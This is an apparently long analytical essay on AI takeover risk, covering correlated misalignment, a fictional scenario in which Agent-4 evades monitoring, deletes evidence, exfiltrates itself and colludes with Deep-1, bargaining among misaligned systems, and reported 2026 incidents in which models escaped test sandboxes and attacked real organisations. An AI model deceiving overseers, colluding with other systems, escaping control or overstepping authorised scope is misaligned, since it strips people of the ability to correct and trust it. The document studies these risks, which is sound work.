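| One misaligned | 38.4% | 19.2% | 0% |
| Two misaligned | 9.6% | 4.8% | 0% |
| All three misaligned | 0.8% | 10.4% | 20% |

The average number of misaligned systems is 0.6 in every column. Whether correlation is good or bad depends on what one misaligned system can do. If it can take over no matter what the others do, the danger is having at least one. This is much more likely when failures are independent (48.8%) than when they are correlated (20%), because each extra developer adds another chance of a misaligned system. If aligned systems can reliably stop misaligned ones, the danger is having no aligned system, which is much more likely when failures are correlated (20%) than when they are independent (0.8%).

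A single leader far ahead of everyone would give a 20% risk. Let q be the chance that misaligned systems win when at least one aligned rival exists. With three independent systems,

takeover risk = 0.8% + 48% × q

This equals 20% when q is 40%, so three systems are safer than one only if the misaligned ones lose more than 60% of the time. The break-even point is the same in the middle column because correlation reduces the extra danger and the extra protection in the same proportion. With full correlation, the number of developers makes no difference.

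But a close race could make each system more likely to be misaligned, since developers might cut precautions to keep up. If racing raised each system's chance of misalignment from 20% to 30%, the break-even value of q would fall to about 27%. These inputs are illustrative, because nobody knows how likely any future system is to be misaligned.

### Why systems might fail together

Developers train on much of the same text, use similar methods and hire one another's researchers. If a popular training method rewards a model for appearing well behaved, every company that uses it could end up with a model that has learned to do that. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) raises this problem for a single developer that combines several safety techniques as defence in depth, where a second technique adds no protection if it fails in exactly the same conditions as the first. Likewise,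 if three developers all rely on the same flawed technique, none of them offers a safer alternative.

Distillation could pass on a leading model's faults along with its skills. It's unclear how much would carry over, especially if the trailing developer does a lot of its own reinforcement learning afterwards. Weight theft creates the closest link between two developers' systems, because the thief starts with the same model and the same goals.

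Systems differ partly because companies write different goals for their models, spend different amounts on safety and make different choices about whether people can read a model's reasoning. Luck in training also matters. The way trailing developers keep up probably matters too, since a narrow gap between developers that copy each other should produce more correlated failures than an equally narrow gap between developers that work independently.

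Two systems misaligned by the same flawed method could still have different goals, and the 20% figures cover only whether each system is misaligned. For people to face all of the systems at once, the systems also have to cooperate. *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, argues that AI systems may eventually coordinate well enough for many of them to turn on people at the same time.

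### Agent-4 finds an ally

The most detailed account of how this could happen is Steven Veld's scenario for the AI Futures Project, in which NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs trail OpenBrain by one month and China's DeepCent trails it by more than six.

In early 2027 China steals OpenBrain's Agent-2, and DeepCent retrains it as Deep-1. OpenBrain and NeuroMorph let their models reason in "neuralese", an internal code that people can't read. Elaris finds that neuralese makes cheating harder to catch, so it keeps its models' reasoning in readable text for now.

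The companies also race to sell their models. NeuroMorph's Neuro-2 speeds up a hospital network's software by removing a safety check, and four patients die after receiving extra doses of medication. The model's records show that it had identified the risk but did not report it. Protests follow, and Congress requires the companies to submit their frontier models for government testing. NeuroMorph raises the share of its compute spent on safety from 4% to 9%. Elaris then uses NeuroMorph's research on reading models' internal activity to build Elara-3, which reasons in neuralese without the earlier misbehaviour.

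In September OpenBrain builds Agent-4, which secretly works against its makers and expects them to find out. Agent-4 helps run OpenBrain's security and lets the next Chinese theft succeed. This gives it computers to run on, a possible ally, and deniability if OpenBrain finds out.

Deep-1 is also misaligned and already does most of DeepCent's work. The staff tell it to study the stolen copy carefully, but it gets around their monitoring and starts negotiating with Agent-4. The two systems merge into one collective of hundreds of thousands of copies across DeepCent's operations, which makes it hard for either to betray the other. Agent-4's ideas make Deep-1 so much more capable that DeepCent renames it Deep-2.

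In October someone leaks a memo about Agent-4's misalignment. Elaris and NeuroMorph merge, and the President orders Elara-3 and Agent-4 to test each other. Within a week the two systems run hundreds of tests that would have taken people months to devise. Elara-3 becomes more confident that Agent-4 is misaligned, but Agent-4 has already removed the worst evidence from its records and draws attention to anything suspicious Elara-3 has done. Human experts find the results ambiguous. The White House concludes that Agent-4 is more likely than not misaligned and has OpenBrain shut it down, while Elara-3 keeps running under strict controls.

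DeepCent also freezes its copies of Agent-4, but by then Agent-4 has sent itself to crypto-mining farms and small cloud providers. In November, Agent-4 publishes its own weights and offers to help dozens of governments. The US threatens sanctions and sets aside 15% of its AI compute for countries that agree to inspections. More than a dozen countries refuse, including Russia, India and Brazil, and Agent-4 gets into their military systems. By now the US has fallen behind China for the first time. The President transfers most of OpenBrain's compute to Elaris, which puts 20% of its total compute into alignment and control and narrowly regains the lead by December.

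Agent-4 and Deep-2 estimate their chance of a successful takeover at only 10%, and most of that depends on turning countries against one another. Iran attacks an Elaris data centre with drones, and Russia and China threaten a nuclear response if American AI progress continues. The US limits its retaliation, which prevents the world war that would have given the two systems their chance.

Deep-2 and Agent-4 offer Elara-3 a settlement. They will leave Earth alone, and in return Deep-2 gets 50% of the rest of the universe, Agent-4 gets 25%, and Elara-3 looks after the remaining 25% for the United States and its allies. Elara-3 agrees and informs the White House. The three systems design a new AI, Consensus-1, to enforce a public arms control treaty and, secretly, the division of space. Humanity survives and prospers, but permanently loses three quarters of the space it could have had.

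The narrow gap between American developers helps people in this story. Elara-3 is capable enough to examine Agent-4, and the government can shut Agent-4 down while keeping a strong model from another company. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has to fall back on a much weaker model. But Elara-3's examination is useful only because it doesn't share Agent-4's misalignment. If both had been misaligned, they could have vouched for each other, as Deep-1 does when DeepCent's staff ask it about the American results.

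### What Veld took from it

Veld thinks a narrow race has three main effects. Competition intensifies, which raises the risk because companies move compute from safety to capabilities. Companies rush to sell their models because they need the money, so powerful systems reach the public sooner. He thinks this probably reduces the risk, because people notice what AI can do and demand more scrutiny. Finally, the world gets a wider variety of powerful systems, which makes it more likely that at least one is aligned and also that at least one is misaligned. He is unsure how this affects the risk.

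Veld gave competition little emphasis, so we can learn little about its effect from the scenario. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain already spends only 3% of its compute on alignment, so it has little left to cut. A company that started with a generous safety budget could cut more in a close race.

Readers challenged the claim about public awareness in the comments on the AI Futures Project blog. One argued that four hospital deaths would be forgotten within days, and that people who did care would demand an end to AI instead of better alignment. Veld replied that it was also plausible the public wouldn't care until it was too late. He expects officials in the executive branch to act before voters do.

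The favourable ending depends heavily on Elaris succeeding at alignment. Veld admits that Elaris succeeds partly because he is more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the AI Futures Project. Kokotajlo found the shift from upheaval to a grand treaty a bit too fast and too optimistic, although he says similar things happen quite often in the group's tabletop exercises.

### Whether rival systems would check one another

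A more hopeful view is that several misaligned systems would be too busy fighting one another to defeat humanity. This argument assumes that each system wants to use all available resources for its own goal, which makes every other system a threat to it. For example, two systems that want to fill the universe with different kinds of paperclip can't both succeed.

In a simple version of this argument, a system weighs its chance of defeating humanity against the number of equally matched systems it would then have to fight:

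chance of ending up in control = chance of defeating humanity ÷ number of systems

Suppose a misaligned system has a 1% chance of defeating humanity, and that this chance doubles every year while the number of such systems grows by half. After six years, the system has a 64% chance of defeating humanity and, if every system is equally likely to end up in control, a 5.6% chance of doing so itself, so it does better by waiting. If instead the chance of defeating humanity grows by half every year and the number of systems doubles, its chance of ending up in control falls to 0.4% after three years, and its best option is to attack at once with a 1% chance of success. Weak systems would then make a series of attacks that would almost certainly fail but would at least warn people.

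A narrow lead could produce the same haste. Suppose the leader's system has a 20% chance of taking over today and would have a 50% chance after six months of preparation. With a six-month lead, it would wait. But if two equal rivals will appear next month, waiting would leave it with about a 17% chance (a third of 50%), so it would do better to attack now. The attack would come sooner but be more likely to fail.

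A system in this position could also sabotage other developers, or provoke a small disaster with a rival's system to make people more cautious about building new ones. It could report a rival to humans, which would earn it trust and remove a competitor. Several systems might join forces against whichever was closest to winning, and help people in the process. This is the main reason to expect protection from a group of misaligned systems, but they would still have no reason to prevent harm that affected only people.

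The case against lasting alliances treats cooperation as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, even though both would do better if they cooperated than if they both betrayed. In one illustration, two systems that both hold back each have a 50% chance of winning. If one strikes first, it gets 51% and its victim 10%, and if both strike, they get 20% each. Striking is better whatever the other does, but if the other holds back, it adds only one percentage point to the striker's chance of winning. If striking first gave 49% instead, two systems that trusted each other would both do best by holding back. The conclusion depends on how much a surprise attack improves the attacker's chance of winning, which nobody knows.

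Critics of the battle royale argument also point out that fighting destroys some of what the systems are fighting over. Suppose a war between two evenly matched systems would destroy 20% of the prize. Each can expect 40% from fighting, so both would do better under any split that gives each more than 40%. They could even agree to build a successor that pursues a mixture of their goals. The political scientist James Fearon made a similar argument about states in 1995, and explained wars largely by private information and by promises that states can't be trusted to keep. Those problems could affect AI systems too. Some people think AI systems could overcome them by letting each other inspect their code and goals, while others doubt that any agreement between systems that want everything would last.

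Veld's two misaligned systems can trust each other because neither can seize power alone, so neither gains from betrayal. Mutual dependence no longer secures that trust once Elara-3 might become powerful enough to defeat them both, so all three build Consensus-1 to enforce their deal. Governments have to trust an AI they didn't design, and many don't know about the secret half of its instructions.

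The terms of the deal are harder to believe. Agent-4 and Deep-2 estimated a 10% chance of winning, yet they get 75% of space. Veld attributes this to Elara-3 wanting to avoid the deaths a war would cause and being as averse to risk as the people it represents. That could justify offering more than 10%, but 75% would require either extreme caution or a very destructive war. Agent-4 and Deep-2's willingness to cause harm helps them in the negotiations.

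One reader asked why Agent-4, which is much smarter than Deep-1, wouldn't seize control once the two had merged. Veld answered that DeepCent's staff trust Deep-1 more than an American model and could shut Agent-4 down on Deep-1's advice. He added that without the merger Deep-1 is nearly certain to lose to the Americans, who have more compute, so it is desperate enough to gamble. He conceded that a more gradual merger would probably have been more rational.

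China's distance from the frontier therefore makes the alliance more attractive. A system from a developer only weeks behind might expect to win by itself and prefer to expose Agent-4. Deep-1 could have reported Agent-4 to DeepCent's staff, but it would still have been losing the race.

Any aligned systems would have advantages of their own. Veld thinks that a system telling the truth has an easier time in the long run, because false stories contain inconsistencies, and that people would back it with their resources once they knew which system to trust. Misaligned systems, however, can use any kind of attack that is easier to carry out than to stop, and they don't have to ask permission or obey the law. Elara-3 regains the lead mostly because the US gives it more compute.

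On balance, rivalry between misaligned systems is a weak protection. While people can still shut them all down, the systems have good reasons to cooperate against them. The systems have more reason to fight each other once people can't interfere, but by then a fight no longer protects anyone. An aligned rival is much more useful, but whether one exists depends on how correlated alignment failures are across systems.

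### Four companies and one tester

Nobody has observed misaligned systems forming an alliance, but there is some evidence on whether different developers' systems fail in similar ways. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all disclosed that their models had acted outside their authorised scope and broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests.

All four companies used the same outside tester, Irregular. Its exercises asked models to break into fictional companies. The models were supposed to stay inside a simulated network, but the test environment had live internet access by mistake. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that one fictional target shared its name with a real website, and that in a small number of runs a model attacked the real site.

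| Developer | What its models did | What happened when they saw signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Broke into three organisations' systems in six test runs | One model carried on, one talked itself into believing it was still in a simulation, and one stopped |
| Google | Broke into three companies' systems in May | The model stopped each time, according to Google |
| OpenAI | Reached the internet and acted against outside systems | Not stated in the accounts cited here |
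| Meta | Broke into an outside service | Not stated in the accounts cited here |

The four disclosures looked like unrelated failures because they came out separately over seven weeks. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, argues that four laboratories losing control of four models would raise concerns about AI capability, while one badly configured test environment raises concerns about managing a supplier. If each company had an independent 20% chance of such an incident, the chance of all four having one would be only 0.16%. A shared tester makes four incidents much less surprising.

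The companies' accounts don't fully fit a single cause. Irregular traces the issue to one evaluation scenario, but Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three fictional scenarios. All three involved mistaken internet access, but the shared company name explains only some of them. Irregular said the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, but The Record, a cybersecurity news site, pointed out that it never gave a total.

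The models also behaved similarly, with systems from several developers mistaking real targets for simulated ones and attacking them. Irregular thinks this reveals little about any particular model, because the real website had poor security and most frontier models could have broken into it. But the same unusual situation misled systems trained by different companies, which is a reason to expect correlated failures.

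The models behaved less uniformly once they saw signs that the targets were real. Opus 4.7, Anthropic's oldest model in the review, recognised that it was attacking a real company and continued. Mythos 5 correctly suspected that it was on the internet, then convinced itself that it wasn't and published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems. An unreleased research model stopped on its own. Anthropic suggests that newer models may respond better, but warns that six runs without a controlled comparison can't establish this.

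None of this shows that the models wanted to take over. They had been instructed to attack a target, and Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access. Anthropic found no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own, trying to copy itself elsewhere or deliberately escaping. Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* reports that Google doesn't regard its incidents as misalignment, because Gemini stopped when it realised what it was doing. A system planning a takeover would have had reasons to hide its actions and keep its access for later.

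The companies have an interest in blaming the test environment, though, and a stricter reading is reasonable. A model that recognises a real victim should stop and tell someone, whatever its instructions were. Opus 4.7 didn't, and Anthropic accepts that the lengths Mythos 5 went to were not ideal. These are modest alignment failures, in which the model gives too much weight to finishing its task. Agent-4 is very different, because it has settled goals of its own and conceals them.

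Other incidents in 2026 had different causes. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July escaped their test environment by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that Claude Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions during a test by AISI. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, so a configuration error can't explain those actions. These cases are better evidence that models overstep their limits, but they also happened during tests of hacking ability. In Anthropic's case, some or all of the usual safeguards against misuse were switched off.

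We therefore can't tell from the incidents where real systems fall between the independent and fully correlated columns. To find out, a tester would have to run several developers' models through the same properly sealed scenarios many times and check whether the models that misbehave do so in the same scenarios.

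## Lead size and whether one system or many end up in control

Even when several powerful systems exist, the leading one can end up in control if it turns its head start into an advantage the others can't resist and uses it before they catch up.

### Decisive strategic advantage

The term "decisive strategic advantage" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), a reading-group summary of the book's fifth chapter, defines it as enough technological and other superiority to dominate the world. Its holder could use it to form a singleton, Bostrom's word for a single decision-making agency strong enough to solve every major global coordination problem.

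Whether a project gains enough of an advantage to take control depends on how far ahead of the others it is. Bostrom found that leading projects in past technology races were usually a few months to a few years ahead. The same lead would give a larger advantage in a faster takeoff, meaning a quicker passage from human-level AI to superintelligence.

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein quote an example from the book. A project needs nine months to get from human-level AI to the crossover point, after which the system's own work drives most of its improvement. It needs another three months to reach strong superintelligence. If the leader starts six months ahead, it reaches strong superintelligence in month 12, and the follower doesn't reach the crossover until month 15.

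With a three-month lead, which is closer to the gap between the top American companies in May 2026, the follower reaches the crossover just as the leader becomes superintelligent. The leader has three months to act before the follower becomes superintelligent too. The example also assumes the slow part comes first. If the crossover came after three months and the rest took nine, a follower six months behind would be three months past the crossover when the leader became superintelligent.

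Bostrom thinks a superintelligence would be more likely than a human group to use such an advantage, partly because people are averse to risk. A government would probably not gamble on an even chance of ruling the world or being destroyed, but an AI system that wanted the resources of the whole universe might.

The closest historical case is the United States between 1945 and 1949, when it alone had nuclear weapons. Readers of KatjaGrace's summary disagreed about whether it had a decisive advantage. One thought it could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities and quickly building more bombs. Another pointed out that the Soviet Union had survived losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany, so losing a few cities wouldn't have crippled it. The United States didn't try to dominate the world, but *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* argues that such restraint is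 unlikely to be repeated, and considers it implausible that several groups would hold a decisive advantage at different times without using it to entrench themselves.

### From a better model to control

The owner of a better model, or the model itself, can take control only by converting the lead in capability into military, cyber or economic superiority and then acting before rivals can respond.

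Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail* predicts that superintelligence will give a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons. *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* describes possible routes to such an advantage, including advanced drone swarms and decisive cyber weapons. It also describes an economic route, in which AI can do most labour and a country's economic power therefore depends largely on how much AI it can run.

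RAND, an American research institute, uses the term "decisive economic advantage" for an economic lead that rivals can no longer close through policy or competition. A leader reaches this point by putting its AI to work and reinvesting the proceeds to get further ahead. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, an article about the RAND report, points out that rivals can match a leader's models without matching its economy. A trailing developer that reproduces every frontier model within six months could therefore still lose.

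These routes take different amounts of time. A cyberattack needs no new factories, so a lead of weeks might be enough for one. Drones have to be manufactured, which takes longer, and reinvestment takes longer still. A leader with a short lead would probably have to rely on cyberattacks or on persuading people.

Amadori, Behrens and colleagues use the term "dominance doctrine" in *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* for the belief that the first developer of sufficiently advanced AI gains overwhelming superiority. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* treats this belief as needing its own defence, because people who want the United States to race often take it for granted.

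In a guest contribution to Katja Grace's summary, the AI researcher Paul Christiano disputes that a small group with a technical lead could outcompete the rest of the world. He argues that new technologies normally spread because their owners make more money by selling them, and that such a group still does research more slowly than everyone else combined. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to do so. That rise would make its budget equivalent to $10 trillion, still a modest part of the world economy.

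Budgets have grown since 2014, and a project with $100 billion would need only a 100-fold increase to reach the same $10 trillion. One reader objected that a project doesn't have to outproduce the whole economy if it can overpower the armies or steal faster than others can produce. Christiano answered that AI looks better suited to production than to war, and that governments would be more likely to confiscate a dominant company's assets than the company would be to plunder the world.

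Rivals may also respond before the leader is ready. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the assumptions behind a race to superintelligence also make the race dangerous. If superintelligence gives a decisive military advantage and states put survival first, a state that is losing has a strong reason to attack early. A visible lead could therefore cause a war before the leader gains that advantage.

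### Kokotajlo's argument from a gradual takeoff

Christiano's objection assumes that one project would have to innovate faster than the rest of the world. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) that this wasn't necessary. He accepted Christiano's picture of a future like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, but still put the chance that one project or AI system would be able to take over the world at more than 30%.

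He started with history and borrowed the Elo system, which rates chess players so that one who is 400 points ahead wins about 90% of the time. He guessed that Germany in 1939 was about 400 points stronger than the entire world of around 1910. He gave several other cases:

- Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and later designs made those ships obsolete in turn.
- In a dogfight against aircraft 30 years older, a modern squadron would be limited only by its ammunition.
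- Small, technologically advanced nations repeatedly beat large empires during the colonial period.
- Any of the Great Powers of 1910 could have conquered Africa, Asia and South America if the other Great Powers hadn't stood in the way.

Kokotajlo concluded that a country 30 years ahead of everyone else could have taken over the world at several points since the Industrial Revolution. The equivalent lead would be 3 years if progress ran 10 times faster, and a little under four months if it ran 100 times faster.

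The colonial cases are ambiguous. In the comments on KatjaGrace's summary, one reader cited Cortés and Pizarro, who each conquered an empire with a few hundred men. Others replied that European diseases had killed many of their opponents and that many local rebels had joined them. Kokotajlo answered that an AI system could also win with local help, for example by advising one side in a war between human factions.

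He then explained how one project could get far enough ahead. Suppose ten projects share a public pool of 1,000 ideas. The leader also has 100 secret ideas, and the other nine projects have 50 each. The leader can use 1,100 ideas and each rival can use only 1,050, so the leader is ahead even though its rivals together discovered 450 secret ideas.

Kokotajlo thought that research would speed up more than leaks would. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to make a bomb. England failed to keep its early industrial technology at home, but he argued that a whole economy leaks much more than one project. He also thought that a leader could keep its best technology off the market, because investors or a parent company can fund an AI company through years of losses. Rivals might pool their discoveries against the leader, but he thought that research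 is harder to pool than trade, and that a successful coalition would be another project with a chance of winning.

His numbers give a short lead less of an advantage than he suggested. He imagined a one-year lead shrinking to six months and claimed that this would still equal 15 to 150 years of Industrial Revolution progress, but at 10 to 100 times the speed, six months equals only 5 to 50 years. Progress would have to be at least 60 times as fast for six months to reach the 30-year threshold. OpenAI's 84-day lead in May 2026 would need a speed-up of about 130 times to reach it, which is above his range.

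### If everything speeds up together

Kokotajlo later found a more serious mistake in his original argument. In his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage), he wrote that the argument was wrong because it confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time.

Suppose the field discovers ten ideas a month and the leader has 120 that nobody else has, which puts it a year ahead. If the field speeds up to 100 ideas a month and nearly all the new ideas are public, the 120 secret ideas give the leader a lead of only about five weeks.

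In the extreme case, everything speeds up by the same factor, including leaks, hiring and copying. If that factor were 100, a company that is a year ahead today would be less than four days ahead. That lead would still represent a year of progress at today's pace, so the company would be no closer to taking control of the world. To stay a full year ahead, it would need the equivalent of a hundred-year lead today, which no company has ever had.

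The outcome differs if each developer makes its own discoveries. Kokotajlo compared this to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway. If one starts three seconds before the other, it stays three seconds ahead, but the distance between them grows. Public ideas act like a strong wind that pushes both cars equally. If the wind provides 90% of the acceleration, the distance grows slightly and the time gap shrinks greatly.

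Real AI development lies between these cases. Published papers, distillation and employees who change jobs help all developers advance, but a leader that automates its research and hides its results depends less on them. Leaks and spying also rely on people, who won't speed up 100-fold. For that reason, Kokotajlo still thought a decisive advantage was "more likely this time around than it was in the past… probably". He guessed that a single company doing about 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would be enough to give it such an advantage.

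How much superiority a winner needs is just as uncertain. Economic reasoning suggests that it would need a large share of the world's output or computing power, since everyone else would resist. But Hitler had almost no resources in 1920 and controlled much of Europe twenty years later. Kokotajlo reports that Christiano agreed that a major nation, though not a company, could pull ahead and win a war easily. Kokotajlo replied that a company wouldn't have to fight the American government, because it could take control through lobbying, activism and "some skullduggery".

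### The polarity problem

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein call the question of whether one system or several will shape the future the polarity problem. Their model has two power-seeking systems, one of which arrives later, and depends on three lengths of time:

- The attack time is how long a system needs to plan and carry out an attack, which means any action that permanently disempowers a rival that has no defence.
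- The defence time is how long a system needs to plan and put up a defence.
- The lag is how much later the second system starts.

Both systems need the same time after they come into existence before they can act freely and plan an attack or defence, so this period cancels out. Counting from the day the first system is ready, it can attack after the attack time. The second system's defence is ready after the lag plus the defence time. Therefore one system wins if

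attack time < lag + defence time

The paper gives average values for one case of each outcome. Read as days, they work out like this:

| | One system wins | Both survive |
|---|---|---|
| Lag | 60 | 15 |
| Attack time | 6 | 30 |
| Defence time | 3 | 3 |
| First system can attack | day 6 | day 30 |
| Second system's defence is ready | day 63 | day 18 |
| Chance that one system wins | almost 100% | about 0.3% |

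In the first case, the attack comes 54 days before the second system exists in a usable form. In the second, the defence is ready 12 days early. The values in the last row aren't exactly 100% or 0% because Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein treat each time as uncertain, with a standard deviation of one to three days.

Each day that trailing developers lag behind gives the attacking system one more day to complete its attack. If a defence takes three days, a system with the one-month lead in Veld's scenario wins by completing its attack in less than about 33 days. With OpenAI's 84-day lead it would have 87 days, and with a six-month lead about half a year. Nobody knows how long such an attack would take.

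People who can't estimate how long the attack, defence and lag will last can still estimate their order. One system always wins if the attack is shorter than either the defence or the lag. In the paper's example, someone who expects the lag to last months and the attack and defence to take days assigns a probability of at least 92% to a single winner. An attack longer than both can still succeed, such as a 30-day attack against a 20-day lag and a 15-day defence.

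In this model, the outcome also depends on whether leads shrink when progress speeds up. Suppose an attack takes 60 days, a defence takes 30 days and the lag is 20 days. The defence is ready on day 50, so both systems survive. If AI makes attack and defence twice as fast but the lag stays at 20 days, the attack comes on day 30 and the defence on day 35, so one system wins. If the lag halves too, the defence is ready on day 25 and both survive.

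Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think attacks will probably be quicker than defences at first, because of how cybersecurity works. Suppose a system has 100 unknown flaws, and an attacker and a defender each find one at random. There is only a 1% chance that the defender has repaired the flaw the attacker found. If the defender finds and repairs 99 of the flaws, that chance rises to 99%. Defence therefore improves as both sides invest more.

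### Whether the first system would attack

A system that could win may still choose not to attack. In a fuller version of the model, each system compares what it expects from attacking with what it gets from leaving its rival alone. It attacks if its chance of winning is above

(value of not attacking − value of a failed attack) ÷ (value of winning − value of a failed attack)

If winning is worth 1, not attacking 0.5 and a failed attack 0.4, attacking is worthwhile when the chance of winning is above about 17%. If rivals would retaliate so harshly that a failed attack is worth 0, this threshold rises to 50%. If a failed attack is no worse than not attacking, any chance of winning is enough.

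Uncertainty about who is ahead also discourages attacks. Suppose a system knows that the lag is six months but thinks it is equally likely to be the leader or the laggard. An attack takes one month and a defence takes two. If the system leads, it will win easily. If it trails, its rival will have either finished a defence or destroyed it by the time its attack would arrive, after seven months. Its chance of winning is therefore at most 50%. Secrecy about capabilities makes the world safer in this case, as it usually does in Armstrong and colleagues' race model.

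Having more rivals also makes attacking less attractive, since the attacker has to defeat all of them to end up in sole control. An attacker with an independent 80% chance of beating each of three rivals would have only a 51% chance of beating all three.

The simple model treats a defence as either absent or complete, so a system that finishes its defence is safe from every later attack, however much stronger its rival has become. In Bostrom's example, the leader has a decisive advantage because it is superintelligent while its follower is still near human level. In the model, that difference in strength has an effect only through the three times, so the model probably understates the leader's chances if progress is very fast. It also leaves out the possibility that people shut the systems down, which would help a follower's developers if they were warned in time.

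### Whether several systems are safer for people

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively judge that an outcome with several systems is safer for humanity than an outcome with one. They suppose that each new system has a 10% chance of being aligned, meaning that its values match humanity's. If one system defeats all the others, people have a 10% chance of a good outcome, whereas if many systems survive, about 10% of them will be on humanity's side.

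The argument depends on the systems' alignment varying independently, which is doubtful because developers share training methods. It also depends on there being many systems. With five independent ones, the chance that none is aligned is still 59%, and only a handful of developers are near the frontier.

An aligned minority would then have to protect people. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein compare humanity to a small state that gains influence by joining coalitions. But small states survive partly because larger ones want to trade with them or keep a rival from controlling them, and superintelligent systems might not need anything from people. The aligned systems could also be weaker. The paper mentions an "alignment tax", meaning that building in human values makes a system slightly less capable. If building in those values also delays the system, a misaligned rival has more time to attack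 first.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that their argument also requires conflict among the surviving AI systems to be rare, since people could die as bystanders in a long war between them. This is the weakest part of their case, because their model assumes that the systems won't bargain. They argue that a laggard has no reason to make concessions, since the leader would still gain from attacking afterwards. The same lack of trust would make a lasting peace harder. They could answer that the survivors have nothing to gain from fighting because completed defences hold permanently in the model, but this depends on the assumption that defences are perfect.

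People may also be in conflict with the systems. Goldstein argues in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that wars between AI and humanity are especially likely to arise from failures of information and commitment, because people can't easily measure what AI systems can do or understand how they work. Having several systems doesn't remove either problem.

The argument also assumes that systems are rarely aligned. If each system instead had a 90% chance of being aligned, there would be a 10% chance that a single winner was misaligned, but a 41% chance that at least one of five independent systems was. One misaligned system could be enough to cause a catastrophe if attacks are easier than defences.

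Finally, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein recognise that more AI projects would shorten the lag, but would also make it harder for humanity to decide not to build dangerous systems, or to detect and disable them. They therefore doubt that adding projects would make people safer overall. They are more confident about making failed attacks worse for the attacker, improving defences and keeping systems uncertain about their position. These measures don't require anyone to narrow a lead, so they look like better advice than relying on the general claim that many systems are safer than one.

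### One person in control of an aligned system

A large lead can be dangerous even if alignment succeeds, because a few people could use the leading system to seize power. *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* (Kastner, 2025), a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in October 2025, describes how the head of a company could do this. The project's members put the chance that a chief executive uses AI to become dictator at 2% to 20% if no AI takeover happens. Assuming a 50% chance of an AI takeover, the overall chance would be 1% to 10%. The estimates rise if they include small groups as well as individuals.

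The scenario requires that developers can give AI systems the goals they intend, and that nobody can reliably check which goals a system has. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that these two assumptions are in tension. The scenario also assumes that one company has a commanding lead and that its head wants power.

The story uses the timeline of *AI 2027*. In the summer of 2027, OpenBrain's chief executive expects the government to take control of the company. He has an AI system that never refuses a request and keeps no record, and he uses it to make OpenBrain's next models secretly loyal to him. The government sets up an oversight committee soon afterwards, but its members don't know about this loyalty. Each generation of models passes it on to the next.

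In one scenario, OpenBrain is three to six months ahead of its American rivals in early 2028. The chief executive's AI persuades the government to merge all American computing power into one project, supposedly to stay ahead of China. The heads of the other companies are suspicious and use their own AI systems to test OpenBrain's, but their systems are too weak to find anything. OpenBrain's AI spreads through the economy and the armed forces, praises the chief executive on social media and helps his ally win the presidency. The chief executive ends up controlling the government through the president, and China's weaker superintelligence negotiates with him over how to divide the world and space.

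In this scenario, OpenBrain's lead makes its rivals' systems too weak to audit OpenBrain's and gives the government a reason to hand the rivals' computing power to OpenBrain. This merger removes the last American competitors, while in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* the same merger gives OpenBrain time to build an aligned system. The AI Futures Project notes that a takeover is harder when several teams stay close to one another in capability. In Veld's scenario, for instance, a rival one month behind is capable enough to test the leader's system.

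In a LessWrong comment on *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, a reader doubted that subtle manipulation by AI would raise the CEO's initially very low chances of success more than tenfold. After others pointed out that the AI in *AI 2027* is vastly better than people at politics, the reader kept the objection only for weaker systems. Kastner considers the story one of a few that seem roughly equally likely, so its details deserve less weight than the general possibility of such a takeover. The person in charge could just as well be a head of state. The AI's loyalty to that person also needn't be secret if the people who notice it approve or feel powerless.

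The AI Futures Project thinks that a sufficiently concerned government could prevent a secret plot of this kind more easily than misalignment. It recommends transparency about what happens inside AI companies, tamper-proof monitoring of all employees, and a rule that AI systems, including internal ones, follow their published instructions. If alignment required a government-run slowdown, the government's supervision would also make a secret plot harder.

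An ambitious chief executive also risks helping a misaligned AI system take over. In this scenario nobody can inspect the system's goals, and a system that is loyal to him looks the same from outside as one that is only using him to gain power.

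## Why the 2021 frameworks left the lead implicit

Recent takeover scenarios give the leading developer's lead in months, and much of what happens in them depends on it. In *Distinguishing AI takeover scenarios* (September 2021), Sam Clarke and Samuel Martin could tell all the best-known scenarios of the time apart without any such number.

### Three variables for seven scenarios

Clarke and Martin compared seven scenarios on three main variables:

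- Speed is whether AI capabilities jump suddenly, much faster than past progress would lead people to expect.
- Polarity is whether one AI system takes over or many do.
- Alignment is which undesirable goals the systems pursue and how they came to have them.

For the third variable, they distinguished two ways training can go wrong. Suppose a developer trains a system to reduce reported crime. The system could succeed by discouraging people from reporting crimes, which is an outer alignment failure, because the developer chose the wrong objective. An inner alignment failure happens when the system learns some other goal that also helped it do well in training, such as not getting shut down.

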